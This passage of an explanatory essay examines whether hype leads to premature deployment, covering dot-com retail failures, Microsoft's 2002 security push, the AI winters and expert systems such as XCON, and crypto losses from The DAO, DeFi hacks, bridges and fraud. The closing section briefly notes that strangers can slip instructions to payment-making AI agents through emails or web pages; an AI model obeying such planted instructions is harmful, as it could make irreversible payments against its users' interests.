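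These figures may overstate the time lawmakers wasted, because a recommendation can come before the equipment is practical. They also stop at the date of the law, so they exclude the time companies then needed to comply.

### Late toys and crashed websites

The dot-com failures did much less harm. Before Christmas 1999, online shops competed aggressively on delivery speed, according to the FTC, which enforces American consumer protection law. Many offered to ship within 48 or 72 hours, or even overnight. Some couldn't keep these promises, and presents arrived late.

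American law required a seller that would miss its shipping date to tell the customer and offer a chance to cancel. In July 2000 the FTC (2000) announced that seven retailers had agreed to settle charges of breaking this rule and pay $1.5 million in penalties. Macys.com, KBkids.com and Toysrus.com would pay $350,000 each. The FTC waived $200,000 of the music shop CDnow's $300,000 penalty because the company was in poor financial condition. The companies did not admit to breaking the law.

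This is the clearest case of haste in either boom. The FTC charged four of the seven retailers with promising shipping dates without a reasonable basis. A shop can tell whether a shipping promise is realistic by checking its stock and how many parcels it can pack in a day, without waiting for a scientific discovery. The duty to notify customers was meant to protect them when a promise failed, but the FTC alleged that all seven had not carried it out properly.

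The existing rule, from 1975, was enough, but some online sellers hadn't realised that it applied to them, according to E-Commerce Times' *Avoiding E-Holiday Heartaches*. The FTC reported that sellers then improved their stock systems and their dealings with suppliers, and its staff found fewer problems the following Christmas. The retailers fixed these failures in about a year. Such failures can be tolerable in an early release because a late toy rarely does lasting damage.

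Other companies had trouble keeping their websites running. The online broker E*Trade had outages on three consecutive days in February 1999, and eBay's auction site was down for about 22 hours that June. A broker's outage can be expensive for customers who want to sell while prices are falling. But traffic was growing quickly and hard to predict, and even a careful company's website can fail. To blame haste, we would need evidence that managers had ignored a test showing their systems couldn't cope.

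### Microsoft puts security first

Security flaws in software were more serious, because one flaw could affect millions of computers. In 2001 two worms, programs that spread between computers by themselves, attacked Microsoft products. Microsoft staff recalled in a retrospective twenty years later that the worms had made some customers reconsider using the company's web server. In autumn 2001 the company paused work on .NET, its new software platform, to train the engineers and look for more flaws.

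On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, sent all employees a memo saying that the company had attracted users by adding features, but that when features and security conflicted, "we need to choose security". The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) reprints the full memo with a scornful introduction. Gates had cited a change to the Outlook email program as a good example of the new approach, and The Register replied that Microsoft had made that change only after "years of grinding public humiliation".

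Another reason for doubt was that this was Microsoft's third security initiative in a year. Cherry (2002) noted this in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing* but gave it a better chance because it came from the top. USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)* reported that about 7,000 programmers would stop development that February for special training, and by April Directions on Microsoft (2002) was warning that the next round of products might be late.

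The long-term results seem to have been good but limited. James Forshaw, a security researcher who contributed to Microsoft's retrospective, thought that exploitable flaws had become harder to find over twenty years, but that larger and more complex products gave attackers more places to look. Microsoft chose the contributors, so his assessment may be biased in the company's favor.

The model of release dates fits Microsoft's earlier habits better than an explanation based on boom money. The company was very profitable and didn't need to impress venture capitalists. Flaws cost Microsoft little as long as customers kept buying its products, but the worms made customers think about leaving. Microsoft changed course without a new law, but only after the attacks had harmed its customers.

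### Were the bubbles worth it?

The economist Carlota Perez and the venture capitalist William Janeway defend bubbles as a way to fund infrastructure. New infrastructure is expensive and may not pay off for decades, so cautious investors won't fund enough of it. During a bubble, people invest because they expect to sell their shares at a higher price, and their money pays for construction. Investors lose their money in the crash, but the infrastructure remains and other businesses can use it cheaply. Perez argues that most of the benefits of a technological revolution arrive after the crash.

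Projects that Parliament authorised during the Railway Mania, between 1844 and 1846, produced 6,220 miles of line, more than half the length of the modern network. Large companies bought failed lines for a fraction of their value and made many of them viable. In the 1990s, telecoms companies likewise laid vast amounts of fibre-optic cable before the crash.

The defence can extend beyond infrastructure to safety. Langlois and colleagues think stagecoaches were probably considerably more dangerous than steamboats. If so, holding steamboats back until their boilers were safe could have led to more deaths, because some passengers would have travelled by coach instead. Steamboats also became safer partly because crews and boilermakers learned from their use.

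These are good arguments for building a lot and tolerating some early accidents, but they don't justify every risk that companies took. Shareholders bear most of the loss when a company builds a railway that nobody needs, but passengers bear it when the company runs trains with inadequate brakes. Shareholders in the 1840s were often naive, and some were defrauded, but they had chosen to buy shares in the hope of a profit. The children on the train at Armagh had made no such choice and had nothing to gain from the money the railway saved on brakes.

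Investors can lose money in a boom without anyone being physically harmed. Unused cable injures nobody, and Parliament could have let investors fund as many railway lines as they liked while requiring block signalling on those that carried passengers. Safety rules would have raised the cost of each line, so fewer might have opened, though nobody knows how many fewer.

The two kinds of loss are harder to separate when a company runs out of money, because it may cut maintenance to survive. Using a technology also has a real benefit if the company learns from it. The Great Northern Railway of Ireland found out in 1878 what happened when a train with its type of brake separated, but it learned nothing more by running the same brakes until 1889.

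## Did premature deployment cause the AI winters?

An AI winter is a period of reduced funding for and interest in AI that follows high expectations. Histories of the field usually describe two, one from about 1974 to 1980 and another that began in the late 1980s. Hardly any AI was in use before the first, so premature deployment is unlikely to have caused it. Companies had deployed hundreds of AI programs before the second. They later abandoned many, but seldom because the programs performed badly.

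### Promises about research

In 1954 researchers from Georgetown University and IBM publicly demonstrated a computer that translated Russian into English. It translated 49 sentences they had chosen in advance, using a vocabulary of 250 words. Newspapers wrote about a "robot brain". The American government, which wanted to read Soviet documents quickly, paid for another decade of research.

Progress was slow, partly because many words have several meanings. To translate "bank", for example, a program has to work out whether the sentence is about money or a river. In 1966 a committee of scientists known as ALPAC concluded that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. The government had spent about $20 million by then, and funding largely stopped afterwards.

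ALPAC compared machine translation with human translation, as a sensible buyer would. It did this before many people relied on machine translation, so when the result was bad, researchers lost their grants but there was little harm to anyone else.

In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council. He argued that many of the field's methods worked only on toy problems because of a "combinatorial explosion". A program that plans by checking every possible sequence of actions, with ten choices at each step, must check 100,000 sequences to plan five steps and 10 billion to plan ten. John McCarthy, a founder of AI, replied that researchers had known about the problem from the beginning.

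Lighthill supported work on industrial automation and on how the brain works but opposed funding for attempts to unite the two in a general science of machine intelligence. British AI research then continued at only a few universities until the government started the Alvey programme in 1983.

In 1974 the American defence research agency, DARPA, cancelled a speech recognition contract worth $3 million a year. The agency had hoped that pilots could give spoken commands, but the program understood only words spoken in a particular order. Hans Moravec, an AI researcher, later said that his colleagues had promised DARPA too much, and then felt they couldn't promise any less in their next proposal.

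These cases support the claim that an exciting story attracts money before there is a working product, but not the later steps in the causal chain, because the funders stopped paying before there was much to deploy.

### Was there a first winter?

The historian Thomas Haigh thinks the first winter is largely a myth. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a 2023 column in Communications of the ACM, he notes that the AI group within the ACM, an association of computing professionals, grew from 1,241 members when Lighthill's report came out to 3,500 by mid-1978. The whole association grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, so the AI group's growth didn't just reflect the growth of computing. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became more common in books during the 1970s.

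Haigh also questions the usual explanation for the cuts. The Science Research Council commissioned Lighthill's report to justify withdrawing money from one laboratory, in Edinburgh. In the United States, Congress barred DARPA in 1973 from funding research with no direct military use. Vietnam-era politicians worried about the military's influence over universities, and the law would have threatened AI laboratories even if they had kept all their promises.

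Membership is a poor measure of funding, since joining a professional group costs far less than running a laboratory. Haigh accepts that the few leading American laboratories may have suffered. Their researchers were also the most likely to write memoirs, which could explain why the winter is so prominent in histories of AI. The standard account is right that some laboratories lost a lot of money, but Haigh has good evidence that the field as a whole kept growing.

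### How an expert system works

Haigh does believe the second winter happened, after a boom in expert systems, which are programs that imitate a specialist's decisions by applying rules. Hillyer (1985) explains in *A Knowledge-Based Expert Systems Primer and Catalog* that each rule has a condition and an action. The program compares the conditions with the facts of a case and carries out the actions of the rules that match. Those actions can add new facts, which may trigger more rules.

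Specialists called knowledge engineers wrote the rules. According to *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, another of Haigh's columns in Communications of the ACM, they interviewed an expert, drafted rules and ran them on test cases. When the program made a mistake, they traced the rules that led to it and asked the expert what to change. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who did most to promote the method, claimed that a few hundred rules could match a professional's judgement.

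Here are two invented rules for checking computer orders:

1. If an order includes a disk drive but no controller card, add a controller card.
2. If an order has more cards than its cabinet has slots, add a second cabinet.

Suppose a customer orders a disk drive, six cards and a cabinet with six slots. The first rule adds a controller card. There are now seven cards for six slots, so the second rule adds a second cabinet, and the order is correct.

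The manufacturer then introduces a disk drive with a built-in controller. The first rule still applies because the order has no separate controller card, so the customer gets a card and a cabinet they don't need, and the program gives no warning. An engineer who had never seen the new drive could avoid the mistake by reading its description and thinking about what a controller does. The program has only the two rules, so it repeats the mistake until someone notices and rewrites the first one.

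### XCON

The most famous expert system, XCON, did this kind of work. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built it, originally under the name R1, for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC let customers choose from many components, so most orders were unique. It had tried and failed to write a conventional program to check them.

By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with an accuracy of 95 to 98 percent and was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. The accuracy figures imply mistakes in 1,600 to 4,000 orders. That was probably tolerable, because DEC could usually fix a wrong order by sending another part.

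Keeping the rules up to date was harder. XCON had 480 rules in its first release and about 6,200 after seven years. Wright (1993) cites DEC's estimate that 40 to 50 percent of its product knowledge changed every year. If half of the 6,200 rules needed changing each year, engineers would have had to revise about 60 a week. Changing one rule could also disrupt others. DEC eventually developed a new programming language to make updates easier.

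By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems. Even if each cost $100,000 a year, the total would have been about $6 million, well below either estimate of the savings. XCON therefore seems to have been a good investment for DEC. But a company with fewer orders could have had similar upkeep costs and saved much less.

### The race with Japan

XCON's success helped to sell expert systems to other companies. By 1985 companies around the world were spending more than $1 billion a year on AI, mostly on their own AI departments. The consultancy Butler Cox (1987) told clients that four years of advances had taken expert systems past the experimental stage and that they were no longer only for pioneering companies. It said there would soon be a "limited window of opportunity" to gain an advantage from them. Advice like this makes companies think they will lose more by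 waiting, whether or not the window is real.

Governments were also afraid of falling behind. Japan's Fifth Generation project, which began in the early 1980s, aimed to build computers that people could talk to in ordinary language. Feigenbaum campaigned for a huge American response, warning that Japan could overtake the United States in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles. Britain responded with the Alvey programme, and European countries set up a joint programme called ESPRIT.

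When DARPA started its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, it promised Congress military applications and chose self-driving vehicles as one of the tests. Haigh explains that the plan assumed existing methods for vision, language and expert systems would be ready for large-scale use once computers became faster. Expectations about money and national strength went beyond what the technology could do, and this time the main investor was a government.

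### The warning of 1984

At the 1984 annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, a panel discussed whether expectations had risen too high. The transcript appeared as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). Drew McDermott of Yale, who introduced the panel, described a worst case for the next five years, which he said some people called the "AI Winter". He thought even a milder version was unlikely.

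| Drew McDermott's worst case | What happened |
|---|---|
| Strategic Computing collapses because its vehicles don't work | DARPA gave up on its self-driving land vehicle at the end of 1987 and moved its computing money elsewhere |
| The Fifth Generation fails and Japan's government leaves computing | The project missed its original goals, but Japan kept funding computing |
| Every startup fails | Most makers of Lisp computers and software had failed by the early 1990s, but some other AI companies survived |
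| Large companies lose interest | Texas Instruments and Xerox left the Lisp business, while other companies kept using expert systems |
| Nobody can get money for AI | American funding fell, but South Korea's rose |
| Researchers rename their projects | Work on neural networks continued under names such as "machine learning" |

The panellists disagreed about how disappointment would lead to cuts. Roger Schank, also of Yale, expected the trouble to start in large companies, which were staffing AI groups with people who had read one book on the subject. He predicted that when those groups produced little, company presidents would complain to senior defence officials, and the government would cut research.

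John McDermott, the creator of XCON, disagreed. He thought people whose AI systems disappointed them would become better informed and try again, as long as some systems were useful. When someone in the audience asked for successful examples other than his own, he named several but admitted he didn't know how widely companies used most of them or how much money they saved. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected many failures and a shakeout among AI companies, but thought government funding would continue and probably grow.

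Schank correctly predicted that funding would fall, but there is little evidence that it fell the way he described. Haigh attributes DARPA's retreat to disappointing results in its own projects and to budget cuts under President Reagan. DARPA's speech recognition research, meanwhile, went well.

### The collapse of Lisp machines

Lisp was the main programming language of American AI research, and ordinary computers of the early 1980s ran it slowly. Two companies that grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology sold expensive machines with processors designed to run it. The market for these machines collapsed in 1987, and the half-billion-dollar industry disappeared within about a year, because general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun could run Lisp just as well for less money.

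That was a disaster for the manufacturers, but their machines worked as intended. Customers stopped buying them because cheaper alternatives became available.

### What became of the early systems

The best evidence on users comes from Gill's *Early Expert-Systems* (1995), which followed up by telephone on a large group of commercial expert systems from a catalogue compiled in 1987. By 1992 about a third were still thriving. Most of the rest had fallen into disuse, a decline equivalent to losing about one in five of the remaining systems each year.

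Gill found that poor technical performance and failure to save money did not explain most of the losses. The main reasons were organisational:

- Users didn't accept the system.
- The company couldn't keep the people who had developed it.
- Nobody managed the change from building the system to maintaining it.
- The company's priorities shifted.

This is evidence against the idea that companies released unreliable expert systems and then had to withdraw them. But organisational and technical problems can be hard to separate. If the developers leave and nobody updates the rules, a system that was reliable when the company installed it can become unreliable as the company's products change. Users may also reject a system because they have seen it give wrong answers.

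The survival rate is also hard to interpret. Companies like to publicise their successes, so the systems in the catalogue were probably better than average, and the rate for all expert systems may have been lower. But companies also retire a lot of ordinary software within five years, and without a comparison group we can't tell whether expert systems did unusually badly.

Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen (2002), in *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years*, describe eight systems they helped develop at Nokia from 1986 onwards. One was meant to pass on experienced engineers' rules for designing radio circuits. The prototype was easy to build, but keeping the design rules up to date was extremely difficult, and only the graphical interface survived. Another system, which designed cables, also had technical problems: it couldn't produce enough of the structures customers wanted, and its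 users found it awkward to correct the designs by hand.

A third Nokia system configured several hundred telephone exchanges. The company stopped using it because that part of its business had shrunk, not because the deployment had failed. Nurminen and colleagues were assessing their own work and chose systems that had been in use for a long time, so their examples are better evidence of how systems decline than of how often they do.

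*A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 systems in use, many of which cut tasks from days to hours or less. Published accounts tend to leave out failures, but these show that the technology had real uses. Most of those uses were probably modest. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins surveyed British companies for Alvey and found that the systems they were using were relatively simple. In a study of the chemicals company DuPont, most of the 130 systems were very small and each built by one person.

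A few expert systems were used for more dangerous work. NASA's NAVEX monitored the console that tracked the space shuttle's navigation during its return to Earth. According to The Computer Museum, the console normally needed three operators, but one could manage it with NAVEX. That left fewer people to catch errors. Still, neither Gill nor Haigh blames the industry's decline on accidents.

### A model of boom and bust

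A market can also collapse when its products work. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, show how this could happen with a mathematical model. Each technology has a supply *x*, a demand *y*, an amount of investment *z* and a market capacity *u*, which limits how far demand can grow. The first three change over time as follows:

change in supply = bz − dx

change in demand = ry(1 − y/u) − αxy

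change in investment = αxy − cz

Investment increases supply, which otherwise decays at rate *d*. Demand recovers at rate *r* and falls as customers get what they want. The term αxy represents sales. Sales attract more investment, which otherwise decays at rate *c*. A large α means sales use up demand quickly and attract a lot of new investment.

A boom can overshoot because investment takes time to become supply. By the time the new supply arrives, earlier sales have used up much of the demand. Investment then falls, supply shrinks, demand recovers and the next boom begins. With the values Roman and Bertolotti chose, the market dies out if α is below 0.001, stabilizes if α is between 0.001 and about 0.005, and rises and falls indefinitely above that.

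They then linked ten technologies, each to five others on average. Strong demand for one technology raises the market capacity of its neighbours, at a rate that depends on a diffusion parameter, σ. With α at 0.001, the linked markets were stable when σ was also 0.001, but went through irregular booms and busts when σ was 0.005. Later booms were generally larger than earlier ones, and demand eventually collapsed to zero. Tiny differences in starting conditions led to very different histories.

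The model's main weakness is that Roman and Bertolotti chose its numbers to illustrate these patterns instead of estimating them from data. They noted that the results resemble a graph of trading in NFTs, digital collectibles recorded on a blockchain, but many other models could produce a similarly jagged line. They discuss the winter of the 1980s but did not fit the model to investment or sales figures from that period. They also assume that market capacity never shrinks, so demand can recover quickly after a bust. That may not be true of a technology that has lost its customers' trust.

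Roman and Bertolotti conclude that another AI winter is plausible, but acknowledge that the model can't predict when it would come or how bad it would be. The model also can't show whether premature deployment makes a winter more likely, because it has no variable for reliability. It does show that a collapse in demand doesn't prove a product was unreliable.

### Why databases survived

Comparing expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables, helps separate the effects of hype from those of upkeep. Relational databases date from the same period and also began as a bold idea that many people doubted. Haigh points out that researchers in universities and company laboratories built impressive prototypes of both, and that startups with university connections sold both. Relational databases became standard in large companies, and Oracle, which sells them, became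 one of the world's most successful businesses.

Haigh attributes the difference to the trouble most companies had building the skills they needed to use expert-system software well. They had bought the software to rely less on scarce experts, but then had to hire other scarce experts to maintain it. The boom made this worse by driving up the wages of AI specialists.

If Haigh is right, the commercial failure depended more on the cost of keeping the systems reliable than on how well they worked at first. A company could have learned that cost by running a small system for a year or two while its products and staff changed. Companies that bought many systems without such a trial did, in one sense, deploy them too early, though they bore most of the losses themselves.

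The funding cuts extended beyond the projects that had failed. DARPA turned from AI towards high-performance computing even though its speech research had gone well. The cuts may have had one benefit. *Between the Booms*, a later column in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI became more varied once people lost faith in the methods that had dominated it. The alternatives included neural networks, which a leading textbook had dismissed in two sentences in 1983.

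## What happened when crypto products went live before they were secure?

A crypto product can lose its users' money in minutes, whereas expert systems mostly failed slowly, and the companies that bought them bore most of the losses. Developers launched some crypto products with faults that ordinary testing would have found or that outsiders had already described. But many of crypto's largest losses had other causes, such as fraud or stolen login details, so they are weak evidence that products were released too early.

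### Why smart contracts are hard to fix

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out automatically. For example, two people betting $100 each on a football match can send their money to a smart contract. It looks up the result afterwards and sends $200 to the winner, so neither has to trust the other to pay.

If the programmer of a betting contract mixed up the teams, the contract pays whoever lost the bet. A bookmaker who made that mistake could correct it, but blockchain payments are usually final. The developers often can't correct the code either, because many contracts are permanent. Some developers keep the power to change their contracts, but then a thief who steals their login details can change them too. Anyone can send instructions to most contracts, usually without giving a name, and can often read the code to look for mistakes.

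Faults this expensive would justify a lot of testing if developers paid for them, but often it is users who lose the money.

### The DAO

In April 2016, developers at Slock.it, a German startup, launched an investment fund called The DAO, short for "decentralised autonomous organisation". It was a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain. Investors paid in Ethereum's currency, ether, and received tokens that let them vote on which projects to fund. The sale had no upper limit, and by 26 May it had raised 11.5 million ether, worth $150 million.

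In *A Call for a Temporary Moratorium on “The DAO”*, Mark, Zamfir and Sirer (2016) asked for a pause. They called The DAO's token sale the largest crowdfunding in history and said The DAO held 16 percent of all ether. They objected to its voting rules, which gave investors reasons to vote against their real opinions.

The loss came from a different flaw, a programming mistake that let someone withdraw money repeatedly before the contract updated its records. Experts already knew about this type of mistake. Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum’s DAO disaster, it’s time to try again* (2026), a retrospective by one of the three critics, reports that a colleague, Andrew Miller, had warned about it in August 2014. On 12 June 2016, after programmers had discussed the problem publicly, The DAO's promoters announced that no funds were at risk, according to R Street Institute's *Lessons from the downfall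 of a $150M crowdfunded experiment in decentralized governance*. Slock.it had a reason to be reassuring because it hoped to get funding for its own product from The DAO.

Five days later an attacker took about 3.6 million ether, nearly a third of The DAO's total. The DAO's rules made anyone withdrawing money move it to a "child DAO" and wait several weeks. The Fortune article had described this as a red flag because investors couldn't get their money out quickly, but the delay also kept the attacker from cashing out. On 20 July most of the Ethereum network switched to new software that rewrote the ledger so that investors could get their ether back. Some users refused on principle and kept the old ledger, now called Ethereum Classic. Investors in a smaller project would have had little reason to expect the same rescue.

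The DAO was a premature deployment because it held $150 million in code with a known type of fault and had no reliable way to stop payments. Hype's role is less clear. The code would have been just as faulty with $1 million in it, so the excitement mainly made the failure more expensive, though a larger sum also attracts more thieves.

In July 2017 the SEC (2017) warned that American securities law can apply to sales of digital tokens. It had concluded that The DAO's tokens were securities, like shares, but it brought no charges. Registering the tokens would have required telling investors about the risks but would not have required repairing the code.

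### Coin offerings

In an initial coin offering (ICO), a company sells new tokens to fund a product that often doesn't exist yet. These sales boomed in 2017 and early 2018, around the time Long Blockchain changed its name.

*Coin-Operated Capitalism* (Cohney, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) compared what issuers promised with what their code did in the 50 initial coin offerings that raised the most money in 2017. Many issuers didn't promise to stop insiders from enriching themselves at investors' expense, and some that did promise this didn't write the protections into their code. Some had also kept an undisclosed power to change the rules. Hoffman told CAIA that issuers were selling tokens on the idea that code made regulation unnecessary, but often left their promises out of the code.

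Few projects had much to show for the money. In late 2018, the accounting firm EY found that only 29 percent of the projects it studied from large 2017 offerings had a working product or prototype. A year is a short time to build new software, but many projects had apparently stopped trying. The economists Hugo Benedetti and Leonard Kostovetsky found that only about 44 percent of projects were still active on Twitter four months after their offering ended.

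Like Allbirds, many of these companies raised money with nothing to deploy except the token contract. Investors relied on that contract from the first day, and it often lacked protections they had reason to expect.

### Lending systems and bridges

From about 2020, developers built smart contracts for lending and trading, known as decentralised finance (DeFi). Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, examined 181 DeFi incidents and counted losses of at least $3.24 billion between April 2018 and April 2022. The two most common types of incident were manipulated prices and harmful interactions with other contracts. Few of the academic papers they reviewed had addressed these types.

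Lending systems are vulnerable to false prices because they lend against collateral without a person checking its value. On 3 December 2026, an attacker got a system called Hydration to value a token tracking American shares at $2 billion, a price any human lender would have questioned. The attacker borrowed about $2.23 million against one hundredth of a token, according to DefiLlama's *Crypto Hacks*.

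A bridge lets people use a coin from one blockchain on another. It locks up the original and issues a substitute, so a popular bridge holds a huge number of coins. Immunefi's *The Ecosystem Vulnerability Scoreboard* counts nine bridge thefts in 2022 that took $1.9 billion, or 73 percent of that year's losses in decentralized finance (DeFi). Most of the bridges that failed relied on a small group to approve transfers.

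Nomad, one of the nine, lost about $190 million in August 2022. The FTC later alleged that Nomad's operator had released inadequately tested code that June, and the operator settled the case in December 2025. If the allegation is correct, this is one of the crypto cases that most closely fit the pattern of premature deployment.

A bridge used by KelpDAO lost $292 million in April 2026. It required approval from only one verifier, so a thief had to deceive only that verifier. Immunefi found that 47 percent of applications on the same messaging system also relied on one verifier, which their developers should have known to avoid after the thefts of 2022.

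### The cost each year

Published totals vary with what each source counts:

| Year | All crypto thefts | DeFi only |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $3.8 billion | $2.62 billion |
| 2023 | More than $1.3 billion | – |
| 2024 | $1.27 billion | $534 million |
| 2025 | $2.51 billion or $3.4 billion | $680 million |
| 2026 | $8.86 billion, to early December | $940 million, to the end of June |

In the first column, the 2022 figure and the higher 2025 figure come from the research firm Chainalysis. OCCRP's *$3.8 Billion in Crypto Stolen Last Year, Mostly by North Korea* reports the first, and The Block's *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025, attacks on individual wallets rise* reports the second. *Crypto Hack Losses Triple in 2026* (Francis, 2026) gives the lower 2025 figure. The other figures in that column come from DefiLlama. Blockworks' *The 5 biggest DeFi hacks of 2023* (2023) reports the one for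 2023, and CoinGeek (2024) reports the one for 2024. The DeFi column uses Immunefi's figures up to 2025 and *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset* (2026) for 2026.

Most of the 2026 total comes from one theft on 29 October, when hackers took $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) describes how they did it. One engineer had downloaded a tool that the hackers had tampered with, and another had downloaded malicious code after interviewing for a fake job. The hackers then took over the computers of staff who worked on Binance's wallets, partly by using one of its own AI tools.

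A rushed launch is unlikely to explain the theft, which didn't depend on a faulty smart contract and happened when Binance was nine years old. But the company was not ready to respond. It had to work out new procedures for cancelling the hackers' permissions, and the last transfer took place nearly four hours after the first. Binance said it would repay its customers.

Without the Binance theft, the 2026 total is about $2.5 billion, almost the same as Francis's figure for 2025. But the 2025 figure includes a $1.4 billion theft from the exchange Bybit, reported in Fortune's *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto* (2025). Without the largest theft in each year, losses more than doubled, from about $1.1 billion to $2.5 billion.

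Still, much of that was not due to bad contracts. DeepStrike's *DeFi hacks exploits statistics* cites figures for the first half of 2026 from TRM Labs, a company that traces crypto payments. Of 207 hacks, 125 exploited smart contracts. Breaches of infrastructure, such as keys and servers, made up about 15 percent of the hacks but caused 76 percent of the losses.

### Rushed products or more money to steal?

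Losses might rise in a boom because developers rush, or because there is more to steal. Dividing DeFi losses by the money held in DeFi helps separate these explanations. The ratio should rise if products become less secure, but stay roughly the same if only the amount of money changes.

| Year | DeFi losses | Money held in DeFi | Losses as a share of money held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $2.62 billion | $54 billion to $253 billion | 1.0 to 4.9 percent |
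| 2024 | $534 million | $137 billion | 0.4 percent |
| 2025 | $680 million | $150 billion | 0.5 percent |

The amount of money in DeFi fell so far in 2022 that a single figure for the year would be misleading. The upper figure is the peak that Zhou and colleagues give for the years up to April 2022, and the lower is what BeInCrypto reported later that year. The 2024 figure comes from Immunefi's *Crypto Losses 2024 Report*, and the 2025 figure is for May. The ratios are rough, but even the lowest one for 2022 is about twice those for 2024 and 2025.

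DeFi became safer per dollar while Bitcoin rose to record prices, which counts against the idea that every boom makes products less secure. Chainalysis saw the same change. According to The Block, successful attacks had usually increased in earlier cycles as more money flowed into DeFi, but losses stayed low in 2025.

The number of hacks doesn't follow crypto prices closely. Immunefi's *What an Onchain Hack Actually Costs* counts 71 hacks in 2021, 66 in 2022, 97 in 2023, 94 in 2024 and 97 in 2025. Bitcoin was far cheaper in 2023 than in 2025, but both years had 97 hacks.

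Haste may still explain part of the damage in 2022, since thieves can attack a product months after its developers rushed to launch it. Immunefi reports growing losses on newer blockchains such as Base, where it thinks adoption has outpaced security. But when Immunefi excludes one large theft that hit several blockchains, Base lost about 0.6 percent of the money it held in 2025, compared with 0.42 percent on Ethereum. Immunefi warns against reading much into such small differences. It sells security services, so it benefits if developers believe that the danger is real and that protection works.

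Developers got better at preventing attacks they had seen. A flash loan lets someone borrow a large sum without collateral, as long as they repay it within the same transaction. Attackers used these loans to distort prices, and these attacks accounted for 54 percent of DeFi losses in 2020. By 2025 the share was below 1 percent, because developers had adopted standard defences such as averaging prices over time.

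More checking before launch doesn't always help. In November 2025 an attacker took about $128 million from Balancer, a trading system, by exploiting tiny rounding errors. Eleven audits had missed the flaw, according to CryptoSlate's *DeFi’s old hack vectors are fading*. The same code ran on six blockchains, so the attacker was able to take money on all six within half an hour. If Balancer's developers commissioned that many audits, they were probably not rushing to launch.

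In *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset*, projects with a known audit lost an average of $10.6 million per incident, while those without one lost $3.1 million. Two thefts, from KelpDAO and Drift, account for $577 million of the audited projects' losses, and leaving them out cuts the audited average to $2.2 million. Both involved a compromise of the people or equipment that authorised transactions, which an audit of the code might not cover. The dataset omits projects that nobody hacked, so it can't be used to measure how many thefts the audits prevented.

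### Terra and FTX

Unreliable software did not cause the two most famous crypto collapses of 2022. One was TerraUSD, a stablecoin, which is a token meant to keep a fixed value, in this case one dollar. Most stablecoins are backed by reserves of dollars or similar assets, but TerraUSD relied mainly on a promise that anyone could exchange it for a dollar's worth of another token, Luna, which the system created as needed.

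Holders of TerraUSD could exchange each token for a dollar's worth of newly created Luna. When Luna was worth $80, exchanging a million TerraUSD created 12,500 Luna. In May 2022, holders lost confidence and rushed to exchange their TerraUSD. The new Luna pushed down Luna's price, so the next exchange had to create even more. At one cent per Luna, exchanging a million TerraUSD created 100 million Luna. The two tokens lost about $40 billion in value within days.

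TerraUSD's software worked as designed, but the design was unsound, so looking for programming mistakes would not have helped. TerraUSD's founder, Do Kwon, also falsely claimed that the system had corrected itself after the coin slipped below a dollar in 2021. In fact, a trading firm had secretly bought TerraUSD to prop up the price. Kwon pleaded guilty to fraud in 2025.

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the crypto exchange FTX, let his own trading firm spend about $8 billion of customers' deposits. FTX's software had a special setting that let the firm run up debts no other customer could. The setting worked as insiders intended, so better testing would not have protected customers. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023.

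Unreliable AI has more in common with The DAO and Nomad, where software did things its makers had not intended, than with Terra and FTX. DefiLlama puts all recorded DeFi losses at $9.4 billion. Adding the losses from Terra and FTX would make that total six times as large and greatly exaggerate the cost of releasing unreliable software.

### What regulators did

After its report on The DAO, the SEC brought many cases against coin offerings, mostly for selling unregistered securities or misleading buyers. Having to describe risks may prompt a company to look for them, but the SEC did not set standards for testing code.

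The European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets regulation (MiCA) took full effect at the end of 2024. It requires token issuers to publish information about their tokens, exchanges to get a licence, and stablecoin issuers to hold reserves. Issuers have to report the result of any audit of their technology but don't have to commission one.

MiCA does more for reliability by making companies that store customers' tokens liable for losses that are the company's fault, which gives them more reason to test. A separate EU law on digital resilience also requires licensed crypto companies to test their systems and report serious incidents. But MiCA doesn't cover services that run without any company in control, and many DeFi developers would say this describes their own products.

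The American GENIUS Act, signed in July 2025, requires issuers of dollar stablecoins to hold a dollar of safe assets for each token and to publish their reserves every month. Those rules address Terra's weakness but not The DAO's. The law also requires regulators to set standards for managing technical risk, and issuers must be able to freeze tokens when a lawful order requires it. Freezing can help limit the damage when other protections fail. BNN Bloomberg's *World’s biggest crypto heist* (2026) reports that stablecoin issuers quickly froze about half of what the hackers took from Binance.

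American enforcement became more lenient in 2025. The SEC dropped its case against the exchange Coinbase, and the Justice Department disbanded its crypto enforcement team. The Coinbase case was about registration, so dropping it removed no technical standard. The FTC did treat poor testing as an offence in its case against Nomad's operator, but it brought that case more than three years after the theft.

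### What carries over to AI agents

An AI agent that can make payments shares some of the dangers of a smart contract. Its mistakes may be irreversible, especially if it uses a crypto wallet. Strangers can also try to give it instructions by sending it an email or writing a web page that it reads.

Crypto's public code is a safeguard that most AI agents lack. Outsiders can inspect many smart contracts before using them, and the blockchain records thefts, so researchers can add up the losses. Companies keep most leading AI models secret and may not tell anyone when an agent fails. Even a reviewer with full access can't check a model line by line the way an auditor checks code.

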